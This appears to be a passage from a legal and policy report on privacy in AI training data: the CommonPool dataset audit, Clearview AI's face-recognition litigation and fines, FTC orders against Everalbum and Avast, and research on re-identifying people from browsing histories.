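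A keyword search for CVs and cover letters found 3,634 images that could still be downloaded, of which 805 showed a legible document that was not obviously fake. The auditors then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if a public profile or news report shared at least three details with the document, such as a job title, a city and a university. This left 168 documents. Most included contact details, and some included religion, disability, marital status or a criminal record. Some also included other people's personal data, such as referees' phone numbers or children's dates of birth.

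Information about children came mostly from news articles and blogs, and the parents may have agreed to its publication there. It included birth certificates, passports and the hospital picture, whose caption gave the child's full name and condition. The auditors also checked 315 images from sites in certification schemes for COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy, and found that only 14 showed a child's face.

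The auditors confirmed 142 entries that linked a full name to a sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. One was a photograph of a high school student at a queer event. The student had given it to a news site for an interview. About 102,000 images carried location tags from the camera. In a subsample of 5,000, 28.6% of the tags contained precise coordinates.

To test the face blurring, the auditors ran Amazon's commercial face detector on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 images, it detected a face where SCRFD had found none. The auditors checked these images by eye and confirmed human faces in 854; the rest were drawings or false alarms. Of the 854 images, 52 came with a name, 155 came with a location, and 48 showed a child.

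### From the sample to the whole dataset

The small version is a random thousandth of CommonPool, so the 168 matched CVs suggest about 168,000 in the whole. Another random sample would have contained a slightly different number. For rare items, the count varies between samples by roughly its own square root, which here is about 13. A 95% range normally extends 1.96 times that far in each direction. The auditors widened theirs with a Bonferroni correction, which allows for the greater chance of at least one error when someone makes several estimates. Their published ranges match a multiplier of about 2.4, the value for three estimates:

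168 ± 2.4 × √168 ≈ 168 ± 31

This gives 137 to 199 CVs in the sample. Multiplying those figures by 1,000 and rounding outwards produces the published range of 136,000 to 200,000. The rate of unblurred faces, 854 in 100,000 (0.854%), implies about 109 million of 12.8 billion images, with a range of 100 to 119 million.

These ranges account only for sampling error. The true numbers are probably higher, because the auditors searched in English and counted only CVs whose owners had a public profile. The text recognition program, the best of four they tried, picked up only about two thirds of the words in a test on 100 images. The face estimate leaves out faces that both detectors missed, and group photographs in which SCRFD found some faces but not others. However, the CV figure counts images, and copies of the same CV can appear on several sites, so it may exceed the number of people affected.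 Most of the unblurred faces were also under 400 square pixels and would be hard to recognise without a caption.

### Why filtering was not enough

SCRFD performed fairly well. It found faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 images, and the 854 it missed equal only about 3% of that number. Amazon's detector would have helped only a little. In the curators' own comparison, it caught 94% of faces, while SCRFD caught 91%. Because the dataset is so large, even a low error rate means missing faces in about a hundred million images.

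Blurring also protects people less than it seems to. A caption may name the person, and the published face positions make it easier to extract the faces from the original images. The curators found that models trained on blurred images could still guess race and gender better than chance, and that blurring hardly affected the models' performance. The second finding weakens any argument for leaving blurring optional.

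The EDPB recommends filters that spot identifiers by their format. These would catch a social security number in a caption, but not one in a photograph of a card unless the developer first ran text recognition on every image. The regulators also suggest leaving out whole categories of sites, such as social networks used mainly by minors. Much of the information about children in CommonPool came from news sites and blogs, so excluding those social networks would not have removed it.

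### What "publicly available" means in law

US consumer privacy statutes exclude publicly available information. Hong and colleagues argue that the statutes may still apply to a company training on CommonPool, because a page that a crawler can reach is not always publicly available in the legal sense.

Under California's Civil Code, information counts as public if a business has a reasonable basis for believing that the person lawfully made it public or that it came from widely distributed media. Government records also count, but information that the person shared only with a restricted audience does not. Oregon's statute has a similar test. The auditors argue that to have a reasonable basis, a company must know something about who posted an item and for whom. An indiscriminate crawler collects billions of items without finding this out. For example, about 0.4% of CommonPool's images came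 from a single site that showed a login screen in 2025. If the site already required a login when the crawler collected the images, they may never have been legally public, but the dataset doesn't show whether it did.

The auditors also compare California's rules with the GDPR:

| | California | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Effect when data are public | The statute does not cover them | The GDPR still covers them, and the developer needs a legal basis |
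| Who must have made them public | The person, widely distributed media or a government body | For the exception on sensitive data, the person concerned |
| Biometric data | Not public if a business collected them without the person's knowledge | Sensitive if used to identify someone |
| Who must comply | For-profit businesses above certain thresholds | Organisations of any size |

Suppose a job-seeker posts a CV on an open website, mentioning her disability, a referee's phone number and her son's date of birth. In California, a company could reasonably argue that she had made her own details public. That argument would be weaker for the referee and the son, who published nothing. Under the GDPR, all these details are personal data. The company might argue that she had manifestly made her disability public, but Hong and colleagues call this a grey area, because she was writing for employers.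 For the other details, the company would still have to pass the legitimate interest test.

The auditors' argument is strong for leaked documents, copied CVs and credit cards, but weaker for the dataset as a whole, because they accept that some of it probably comes from news sites and deliberate public posts. A company could also argue that a page anyone can open without logging in gives it a reasonable basis, and that the statute does not require it to investigate each item. The auditors ask state legislatures to exclude indiscriminately scraped data and children's data from the exemption, which suggests that the current wording does not clearly exclude them.

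Even if the auditors are right, California's statute probably does not apply to the academics who compiled CommonPool, because it covers only for-profit businesses above thresholds such as $25 million in annual revenue. It could apply to a large company that trains on the dataset. In Europe, the EDPB similarly considers a developer who trains on someone else's scrape responsible for its own use of the data.

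### How owners of images say no

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs that the owners of CommonPool's images, or the sites hosting them, objected to scraping. It covers entries with English captions in two of the official samples. In the larger sample, about 48 million images could still be downloaded.

The researchers searched captions, text inside images and the files' metadata for copyright notices, and found them in 2.6% of the images, which implies about 122 million in the full dataset. Few images had notices in more than one of these places, so a curator who checked only one would miss many. In a separate set of 955 images labelled by hand, 106 had watermarks, which puts the share in CommonPool between 9% and 13%. Software was poor at finding them. On a standard test, 97% of the images that one detector flagged had a watermark, but on CommonPool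 images only 43% did, and the detector missed nearly half of the watermarks there.

The researchers also read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, which together accounted for about 45% of the sample. About 60% of these images fell under terms that prohibit scraping, though few of the terms mentioned AI. Almost half of these images came from hosting and delivery services such as Amazon's, whose terms reveal little about the site where the image appeared. CommonPool records the address of each image but not of the page it appeared on, so even a careful user often cannot look up that site's terms.

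Many site owners use robots.txt to object to crawling. Of the images from sites whose robots.txt named OpenAI's crawler, 93% came from sites that barred it completely. No site that named Google's image crawler barred it completely, so these owners seem to object more to AI training than to appearing in image search. Their objections have little effect on CommonPool. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, but it archived these pages by 2022, before many sites began to restrict AI crawlers. The CommonPool script ignores site-wide robots.txt files, although it respects tags on individual images. It also does not identify itself as an AI crawler, so a site that bars OpenAI by name may still serve its images to someone training on CommonPool.

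Not all of these signals are refusals. A copyright notice claims ownership and may not mention training, so the figure of 122 million is a count of ownership claims, not of objections to training. The owner of a photograph is also often not the person in it, so a photographer who permits scraping cannot waive the privacy of, for example, a child in the picture.

### Whether silence counts as permission

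The EDPB does not accept a missing robots.txt file as consent, but it does want developers to exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping. Zyte, a scraping company with a commercial interest in the matter, objects that platforms set these signals, not their users. Its *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* describes someone who posts in order to be public, and whose wish a platform's "no-AI" policy may override. This is a fair point, but by the same reasoning, a platform's failure to refuse scraping does not show that its users permit it.

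Silence would be better evidence of consent if people knew about the scraping and had an easy way to object. Hugging Face, the platform that distributes CommonPool, offers a tool for finding and removing one's own data, but people must first suspect that they are in the dataset. Those who posted CVs before 2022 could hardly have expected this use. Lee and colleagues therefore favour opt-in consent. That would rule out a dataset like CommonPool, but it can work for smaller collections such as Mozilla's Common Voice, for which volunteers record their voices.

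European regulators do not go that far. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) reports that the regulators' draft describes a text-based system that would generally pass the balancing test without anyone's consent. Its developer uses only openly accessible material that people manifestly made public, leaves out copyrighted content, guards against memorisation and discloses its sources. CommonPool's curators disclosed their sources, down to each link, but did not select images by who had published them.

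### Open datasets, closed datasets and ethics review

Two years before the audit, Gadre and colleagues defended open datasets, writing that many important training sets, including the one behind OpenAI's image model CLIP, are proprietary and therefore hard to investigate. They also warned in CommonPool's documentation that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data. The case of LAION-5B supports their argument for openness. A researcher found child sexual abuse material in it in 2023, the developers withdrew the dataset, and in 2024 they released a version without the links he had identified. Nobody outside a company can inspect a closed dataset this way. Orr (2026) writes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the laws California and the EU have passed on training data would not change that, because they require only summaries.

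But publication also exposes the people in the data. Anyone can search CommonPool for passports, and a corrected version does not erase copies already downloaded. Restricting the full dataset to vetted researchers would preserve much of the benefit with less exposure. Hong and colleagues propose a milder restriction, licences that limit how others may use research datasets, though they admit that enforcement is an open question. They also acknowledge that audits like theirs may push developers towards secrecy.

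The institutional review board (IRB) at the auditors' university decided that the audit did not involve human subjects because the dataset came from the web, even though the work meant inspecting identity documents and a sick child's photograph. The auditors still kept the images on a secure server and altered details in the published examples so that nobody could trace them. They advise IRBs to re-examine their exemptions for web-scraped data and the datasets they have already approved.

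## Clearview AI and the use of faces

Clearview AI, a New York company, collected public photographs so that its clients could recognise the people in them, whereas CommonPool's curators blurred faces to protect people. Clearview's database holds tens of billions of faces copied from the web. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and see where else that person appears online. Five European regulators have fined the company, but none has announced that Clearview paid. Most of its legal trouble in the United States has come from one Illinois statute. Much of the dispute is about the numerical template that software makes from a photograph, because several laws treat the template more strictly than the photograph itself.

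### How a photograph becomes a template

Face recognition starts with a detector, which draws a box around each face in a picture. The software cuts out the box and usually turns and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network then converts the cropped face into a list of numbers called a template, faceprint or facial vector. Apple's Photos app makes templates of 128 numbers, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*.

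To compare two faces, the software measures the distance between their templates. For templates a and b with n numbers each, a common measure is:

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

If the distance between two templates is below a chosen threshold, the software treats the faces as the same person. This works because the developer trained the network to produce similar templates from photographs of the same person. In one common method, the training program takes three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else. It adjusts the network until the templates of the matching photographs are closer to each other than to the third by a set margin.

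Raising the threshold reduces the number of missed matches but increases the number of false ones. The number of false matches also grows with the size of the database. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, comparing one photograph with 10 billion others would produce about 10,000 false matches. Somebody therefore still has to check the candidates that a search returns.

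A facial recognition system can use people's photographs in two ways. A developer may train the network on them, which influences its parameters. After training, the developer can discard the photographs, and nobody can look up the people in them. A company may also enrol people by storing their face templates in a database that clients search, as Clearview did with people who had never heard of it. Enrolment does not change the network, and the company can undo it by deleting the person's entry.

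### Why the GDPR treats the two differently

A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, but it is not automatically sensitive under the GDPR. According to the regulation's preamble, a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow a person to be uniquely identified or their identity confirmed. Article 9 can apply only to photographs processed this way. Japan's new biometric category also specifically covers measurements of the body.

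The distinction between portraits and face templates is practical. If every portrait were sensitive data, a newspaper or school would need an Article 9 exception for each class photograph. A template has little use except to compare faces, and it lets a company link pictures that nobody had connected before, such as a profile photograph and a snapshot taken by a stranger at a demonstration.

In an early German case, Hamburg's data protection authority moved in January 2021 to make Clearview delete its template of Matthias Marx, a local man who had complained. It did not require the company to delete the photographs of him.

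The exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" is unlikely to help Clearview much. A woman who posts a holiday picture has published the picture, but she has never seen the face template Clearview makes from it and may not know that it exists. In many cases, someone other than the person pictured posted the picture.

### How Clearview built its database

A British tribunal heard evidence from Clearview's general counsel about how the system works, and the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) sets out the findings. Clearview's programs visit public websites and copy the images they find. The company discards pictures without faces, though it kept them before 2022. It makes a template of each face and stores similar templates close together so that searches run faster.

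Clearview copies each picture along with its web address, any accompanying text, and the name and description of the social media profile it came from. If the file still records where the camera was, Clearview keeps that too. In January 2022, after searching 3 billion of its images, the company estimated that 2% carried a location. Its chief executive had earlier guessed 10%.

The scrapers do not break into password-protected pages. Clearview's own general crawler respects robots.txt files that block search engines, but the company also buys images from contractors whose scrapers ignore those files. Pictures from a site whose owner refused crawling could therefore still end up in the database.

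Clearview argues that it takes only what anyone can see, as a search engine does. It does collect pictures in the same way, but its searches are different. A Google user normally needs a name or some other detail to find someone, while a Clearview user needs only a photograph, which could come from a street camera. The results can reveal the person's name, relationships, politics and religion, as Judge Hamilton (2026) notes in *In re Clearview AI*, a ruling of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago.

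The defence has had mixed success in American courts. In 2021 an Illinois judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). She held that the state could require consent before a company made faceprints from public photographs, even if the activity had some constitutional protection as free speech. But Hamilton thought the public origin of the pictures weakened the claims of people in states without such a law. He called their claim that Clearview had enriched itself unjustly "speculative", partly because nobody alleged that the company had obtained the photographs by hacking or deception.

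### The European fines

Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, the maximum fixed amount under the GDPR. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was obeying an order to stop collecting French residents' data and delete what it held. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The British fine of about £7.5 million (€9 million) brings the total to nearly €105 million.

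The French regulator, CNIL, accepted that the photographs were public but rejected legitimate interest as a basis for using them. It reasoned that people pictured online do not expect a company to feed their photographs into a face recognition system for police forces. The Cologne judges later considered the same question about Meta and reached a different conclusion, but Meta had notified its users and let them object, while Clearview had not told people that it was copying their pictures.

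Collecting the fines has proved much harder than imposing them. Clearview has no office in the EU, and American courts do not automatically enforce a foreign regulator's penalty. The company called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. The Dutch regulator responded that it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, arguing that the authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. A criminal case could at least make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe.

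### The British appeal

Clearview has fought in court in the UK. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined it £7,552,800 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and to delete what it held. The ICO found that the company had breached many GDPR articles, including Articles 6 and 9. Clearview appealed, arguing among other things that British law did not apply to it.

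The GDPR applies to a company based abroad if its use of data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. A few British clients ran 721 searches in a trial of Clearview's service between June 2019 and March 2020, but by 2022 all its clients were abroad. In October 2023 the first tribunal to hear the case accepted that the clients were monitoring people and that Clearview's work was related to this. It still ruled for Clearview because the clients were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities it considered outside the GDPR's scope.

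The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that the exclusion for state activities does not extend to a private company just because its customers are foreign governments. It also found that Clearview itself monitors behaviour. Passive collection, sorting and storage can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching, when the purpose is to let someone profile people later. According to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*, the judges pointed to "behaviourally rich" images that showed people drinking, smoking, holding money or attending sports events. In *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the ICO welcomed the ruling as confirmation that it can act against companies anywhere that monitor UK residents.

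Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, confirms the hearing in the week of 19 October 2026. The campaign group Privacy International intervened on the regulator's side. Its written argument, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, divides the appeal into three questions:

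- whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour
- whether its work is related to monitoring by its clients
- whether serving foreign governments takes that work outside the UK GDPR

Privacy International argues that the whole appeal fails if Clearview loses on the first question, because the company does not claim governmental immunity for its own activities.

Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour, and the denial has some merit. Storing a photograph of someone smoking is not surveillance in the ordinary sense, and if it counted as monitoring, an internet archive or a dataset like CommonPool might be monitoring people too. A better argument for the regulator is that Clearview sorts its pictures by face. Unlike an archive, which keeps pages as it found them, or CommonPool, which lists images without face templates, Clearview lets a client gather pictures of one person from different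 years and places within seconds. That is much closer to keeping a file on the person.

The company also argues that the deletion order could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. This is plausible, because a photograph rarely shows where its subject lives, and only about 2% of Clearview's images have locations. Clearview could not simply find and delete the images of UK residents. It would have to guess, or delete far more than the order covers. But the company created this problem by collecting faces without finding out whose they were. Excusing a company from deleting data because they are hard to sort would give indiscriminate collection better legal protection than careful collection.

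The Court of Appeal had not announced a judgment by early December 2026. Its ruling will concern only whether the regulator had the power to act. If the regulator wins, the case returns to the first tribunal, which has not yet decided whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine and the deletion order were justified. If the tribunal upholds the fine, the regulator would still have to collect it from a company with no British office.

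### Illinois and written consent

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008. Before a private company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and then get a signed written release. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. FindLaw's text of *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, an August 2026 Seventh Circuit ruling, quotes the lawmakers' reason for the act, which is that a person whose biometrics have been compromised "has no recourse". The person cannot get a new face the way they could get a new bank card number.

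The Act excludes photographs, but courts have applied it to templates that software makes from them. It has no general exemption for public data, so it can apply to a company that copies pictures from open websites. It also lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery. Before that, companies had faced a claim for every scan. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that the limit also covers lawsuits already pending.

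Clearview settled the ACLU's lawsuit in May 2022. It accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with BIPA, and it had to offer Illinois residents an opt-out. Its American customers are now government agencies and their contractors.

A separate group of class actions seeking damages began after the *New York Times* reported on Clearview in January 2020. At $1,000 each, damages for 300,000 people would come to $300 million, more than Clearview's estimated value of about $225 million in January 2024. The retired judge who mediated the talks said that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. The lawyers therefore agreed that the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $51.75 million, if Clearview was sold or listed on the stock market. A court-appointed settlement master could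 instead sell the stake or demand 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since the court's final approval.

The agreement gave ten shares to each class member in Illinois, five to each in California, New York and Virginia, and one to everyone else. All eight original class representatives rejected it, and the lead lawyers replaced them. Attorneys general from 23 states opposed the deal, according to Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*.

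Two class members appealed with the help of the consumer group Public Citizen, which objected that the settlement made people endorse the activity they were suing over. Anyone who accepted a share would profit if Clearview searched more faces for more clients. The settlement also did not require the company to change its practices.

The Seventh Circuit cancelled the approval on 13 July 2026, but for a different reason. Every representative who had agreed to the settlement lived in one of the four favoured states, so nobody had negotiated only for the people who would get a single share. The judges thought Illinois residents probably had stronger claims, but they could not tell whether a ten-to-one ratio was fair when the people receiving less had no representative of their own. They saw no inherent problem with paying people in company stock or letting Clearview continue its business unchanged.

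Hamilton answered the moral objection by pointing out that the two objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current business clearly violates. He left it to legislatures to weigh the danger of surveillance against the database's help in solving crimes. That is a reasonable limit on a court's role in approving a settlement, but it means that people's protection depends on where they live. The parties may now negotiate a new settlement, which need not resemble the old one.

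### Templates made on a user's own phone

Clearview kept its templates on its own systems, but phone software can make them without sending anything to the manufacturer. American courts disagreed for years about whether BIPA applied to such software. In the Samsung case, an app grouped users' photographs by face, and the users could not switch this off. A lower court dismissed their lawsuit, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal because BIPA covers only companies that control the biometric data. Supplying the software did not give Samsung that control, and the users had not plausibly alleged that it could see, change or use templates that stayed on their phones. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) advises companies to design products that keep biometric data on the device and out of the company's control where they can.

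Eight weeks later, on 30 September, a federal judge in southern Illinois let most of a similar case against Apple continue. The Photos app also makes templates on the device, but Apple syncs some of the data through its servers. At a hearing in August, Apple argued that it could not have violated the Act because the data were fully encrypted once they left the device (Swift, 2026, *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case*). The judge, Nancy Rosenstengel, rejected this, reasoning that a company that can lock, move or delete data controls them, even if it cannot read them.

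The Act can therefore apply to a template made on someone's own phone once a copy passes to the manufacturer's servers. Whether Apple also controls the templates that never leave the device, and whether they count as scans of face geometry, are questions for trial. The Seventh Circuit had assumed in Samsung's case that they do count, without deciding the point. Rosenstengel dismissed the claims that rested only on cropped pictures of faces, which fits the distinction between a photograph and a template.

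Apple does not dispute that it never asked Illinois users for written consent. AppleInsider's *Apple Photos faceprint privacy lawsuit pared down a bit, will continue* (2026) puts the case at $32.5 billion, or $5,000 each for 6.5 million people. Consent from users would not cover everyone pictured, because their phones also hold photos of friends and passers-by, who would not see the consent request.

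The ruling makes control the main test, but control is only a rough guide to the risk. A company that cannot read the templates cannot identify anyone with them or train a model on them. But it could change its software later, and users would have to trust it not to. The Samsung approach also requires outsiders to describe a company's control over hidden software before a court will let them demand its internal documents, a practical weakness the judges acknowledged.

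### Rules for training and rules for searching

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage, which closely matches Clearview's method. Companies cannot argue that their interests outweigh people's rights, as they can under the GDPR. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act applies to foreign companies mainly when they offer their systems in the EU or when someone uses the output there, so Clearview's work for American police may fall outside it.

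The ban is also narrow. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, it does not cover collections of faces that developers use only to train or test models, without identifying anyone. A developer who scrapes portraits to train an image generator therefore does not breach the ban, although the GDPR still applies.

Illinois law requires consent for a face scan, whatever the company does with it next. But the law may not apply if a developer works mainly outside the state. In 2019 IBM released measurements of faces from about a million public Flickr photographs to help others build fairer recognition software. Two Illinois residents in the pictures sued Microsoft and Amazon for downloading the dataset. In 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies because the downloading and related work had not taken place mainly in Illinois.

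| | Training a recogniser | Enrolling people in a searchable database |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The developer needs a legal basis; lawyers can dispute whether templates made only for training are sensitive | The templates are sensitive, so the company also needs an exception |
| Illinois law | The developer needs written consent before making face scans, if its conduct has a close enough link to Illinois | The same rule applies if the company controls the templates |
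| AI Act ban | Does not apply if the developer identifies nobody | Applies if the system builds the database by untargeted scraping |

The GDPR row is disputed because a developer can say that it compares training faces only to improve the network, not to identify anyone. A regulator could reply that the network is learning to tell individuals apart.

### Orders to delete models

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has acted on AI training in a case where a company broke its promises to users. The company, Everalbum, ran a photo storage app called Ever. Between 2017 and 2019, it combined millions of faces from users' photographs with public datasets to train its own face recognition software, which it also sold to businesses. Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photographs unless they switched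 it on. For most users, it was on by default until April 2019, and they could not switch it off. Everalbum also promised to delete the photographs of people who closed their accounts, but kept them.

The FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum in January 2021 and made it final in May. The company had to delete the photographs from closed accounts, the face templates of users who had not expressly agreed to face recognition, and every model and algorithm it had developed with users' photographs. Rohit Chopra, then one of the agency's commissioners, noted that earlier settlements had let companies keep software they had built with improperly obtained data.

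Deleting the whole model avoids the problem of removing one person's influence from its parameters. It also takes away the company's gains, which a small fine may not do. The FTC used the same remedy against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. Rite Aid had put pictures of suspected shoplifters into a database, and its cameras flagged innocent customers. The FTC made the company delete the pictures and any models built from them, and banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

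The remedy has limits. The Everalbum case depended on what the company had told its users. A scraper makes no promises to the people in its pictures, so the FTC would have to argue unfairness, as it did against Rite Aid. An order can also come late. By the time the FTC acted, Everalbum had closed its Ever app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said that its newest recognition model used no data from the app's users.

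## Avast and the use of browsing histories

Avast, a Czech security company, sold the browsing histories of its users, who had installed its software partly to stop others from tracking them. Its subsidiary Jumpshot sold the histories to more than 100 buyers between 2014 and January 2020. The FTC brought a case against the companies in 2024 and settled it on terms similar to Everalbum's. Avast had told users that it removed identifying details first, so much of the case concerned whether a browsing history without a name in it still identifies someone.

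### What Avast collected and sold

Antivirus software checks web addresses so it can warn users about dangerous pages. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Avast's programs and browser extensions collected the addresses of the pages people visited, their search queries and the contents of cookies that other companies had placed on their computers. Avast passed this information to Jumpshot, a former rival it had bought in 2013 and turned into an analytics company.

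Most of Jumpshot's products included an identifier that stayed with each browser, so a buyer could follow the same person from site to site. The most detailed product, the "All Clicks Feed", listed every web address a person opened, normally within a single site. In December 2017 the advertising group Omnicom agreed to pay about $2 million a year for the feed across all sites, covering half of Avast's users in six countries. By the time Avast closed Jumpshot, the subsidiary held more than eight petabytes of browsing data and had never deleted any.

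Avast sold browsing data while advertising its extensions as a way to block "annoying tracking cookies", and until October 2018 its privacy policy did not mention the sales. People who installed the desktop program saw a notice, but at least one version claimed that the data were fully de-identified and aggregated (combined into totals for many people). In 2019 Avast asked users of some of its other antivirus products to opt in to the sale of de-identified browsing data, and fewer than half agreed.

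### Why the FTC rejected the claim of anonymity

Before each transfer, Avast ran the data through its own algorithm, which was supposed to find and remove identifying information. The FTC considered this inadequate because each record still described one person's browsing, with exact times, a rough location and the permanent identifier. Some buyers could also connect the records to people they already knew about. Omnicom's contract let it translate Jumpshot's identifiers into those of Neustar, a data broker. Some contracts did not forbid re-identification. Others forbade only linking the histories to details such as a home address, and Jumpshot did not check whether buyers complied.

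The security researcher Wladimir Palant examined a sample that Jumpshot had given to potential customers, covering one week of 2019. It came from a narrower product that was supposed to show only shopping. But one field, meant to record how a shopper had reached the shop, often contained an unrelated page that the person had visited, such as a news article, a webmail session or a pornographic video. Palant (2020) found several ways to get from these addresses to a name:

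- Avast's filter replaced ordinary email addresses with a placeholder but missed those that a website had encoded twice.
- Tracking links for DHL parcels contained the parcel number and sometimes the postcode, which together opened a page naming whoever had received the parcel.
- Google Maps routes often ran from a private address to a museum or restaurant, which suggested where the user lived.

Better software would have caught the email addresses. The map routes are harder to detect because their format doesn't show that one end is somebody's home. Palant concluded that a seller could make browsing data anonymous only by removing so much detail that advertisers would no longer want it.

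Avast says on its support pages that the data were "not tied to identifiable personal information". That may be true in the narrow sense that Jumpshot did not list a name beside each history, but data are not anonymous under the GDPR, or in the FTC's view, just because names are missing.

### The settlement and what it covers

The FTC alleged that Avast had unfairly collected, kept and sold browsing data without adequate notice or consent, had failed to tell users about the sales while promising to protect them from tracking, and had falsely described the data as aggregated and anonymous. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. AVG's *Information Regarding Avast's Settlement with the FTC*, a notice from one of Avast's brands, dates the agreement to 26 June 2024. The Czech data protection authority separately fined Avast 351 million koruna (about €14 million) that year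 for breaching the GDPR.

Avast had to pay $16.5 million and delete the data it had transferred to Jumpshot, along with any models, algorithms and software derived from the data. It also had to tell Jumpshot's customers to do the same, as the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) explains. This goes further than the Everalbum order, which dealt with the company's own models. But Jumpshot's customers were not parties to the settlement, so the order does not itself require them to comply. Some copies may also be hard to trace. For example, Lotame, a data company, had a contract that let it combine Jumpshot's data with its own, build models from the result and license them to its customers.

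The order also bans Avast from selling or sharing browsing data from its own products, or models derived from those data, for advertising. The ban, as the FTC summarises it, does not clearly cover selling the data to an AI developer for training. Such a sale could still be unlawful. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, and two other commissioners wrote that browsing data are "intrinsically sensitive" and that companies selling them without express permission may be breaking the law.

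### How a few known visits identify a person

Suppose a company holds 10 million browsing histories without names, and a buyer wants to find a particular woman's. From her social media posts, the buyer knows that she has visited four sites. If visits to the sites are independent of each other, the expected number of strangers whose histories also contain all of them is:

N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here N is the number of histories, and each p is the share of people who have visited one of the sites. With invented but plausible shares, the number of matching strangers falls quickly:

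| Known visit | Share of people who visited | Strangers still matching |
|---|---|---|
| A regional newspaper | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| A beekeeping forum | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| An airline | 1 in 20 | 0.25 |
| A language school | 1 in 200 | 0.00125 |

A history that matches all four visits is almost certainly hers. The buyer can then read the rest of it, including the search for a fungal cream she told no one about. Real visits are not fully independent, since beekeepers may read the same regional newspapers, so a buyer might need a few more sites. Exact times make it easier to identify her history, because few people open the same article in the same second.

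Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that this works on real data. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed the names and told contestants that no identifying information remained. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, assumed that an attacker knew roughly how and when someone had rated a few films. They gave every record a score, which in simplified form is:

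score = s₁/log n₁ + s₂/log n₂ + … + sₖ/log nₖ

Each s measures how closely the record matches what the attacker knows about one film, and n is the number of subscribers who rated that film. Dividing by the logarithm of n gives obscure films more weight than popular ones. The program accepted the highest-scoring record only if its score exceeded the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations, and otherwise reported no match.

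Eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of the Netflix records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68%, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix data with a few dozen users' public ratings on the film site IMDb and found two very strong matches. One person's Netflix record suggested political and religious views that his IMDb page did not. The IMDb sample was too small to show how many subscribers an attacker could identify this way.

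Browsing histories are just as distinctive. In a 2012 paper, Lukasz Olejnik and colleagues tested which of 6,000 popular pages people had visited and found that 94% of 382,269 users had a unique combination. The browser flaw they used no longer exists, so Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the study at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. About 52,000 Firefox users agreed to share two separate weeks of browsing. The researchers reduced each history to a list of the popular sites the person had visited, ignoring how often. This produced 48,919 different lists, 99% of which belonged to only one user. When they replaced the sites with 281 broad categories, such as types of shopping or news, 97% of the lists were still unique.

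A unique browsing history is of little use for tracking someone unless it also stays similar from week to week. Bird and colleagues could re-identify about half of the people who had visited at least 50 sites, and more than 80% of those who had visited at least 150.

Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* that even less information can single a person out. They analysed a month of browsing by 2,148 Germans who had agreed to take part, and a person's four most-visited sites were unique in 95% of cases. The group was small compared with Avast's 100 million users, and uniqueness falls as a dataset grows, but in the researchers' tests the fall was slight and adding a fifth site made up for it. They also split ten hours of each person's browsing in half and found that the ten most-visited sites were the same in both halves for 80% of people.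 The data date from 2018, and they do not claim that these patterns last for months or years.

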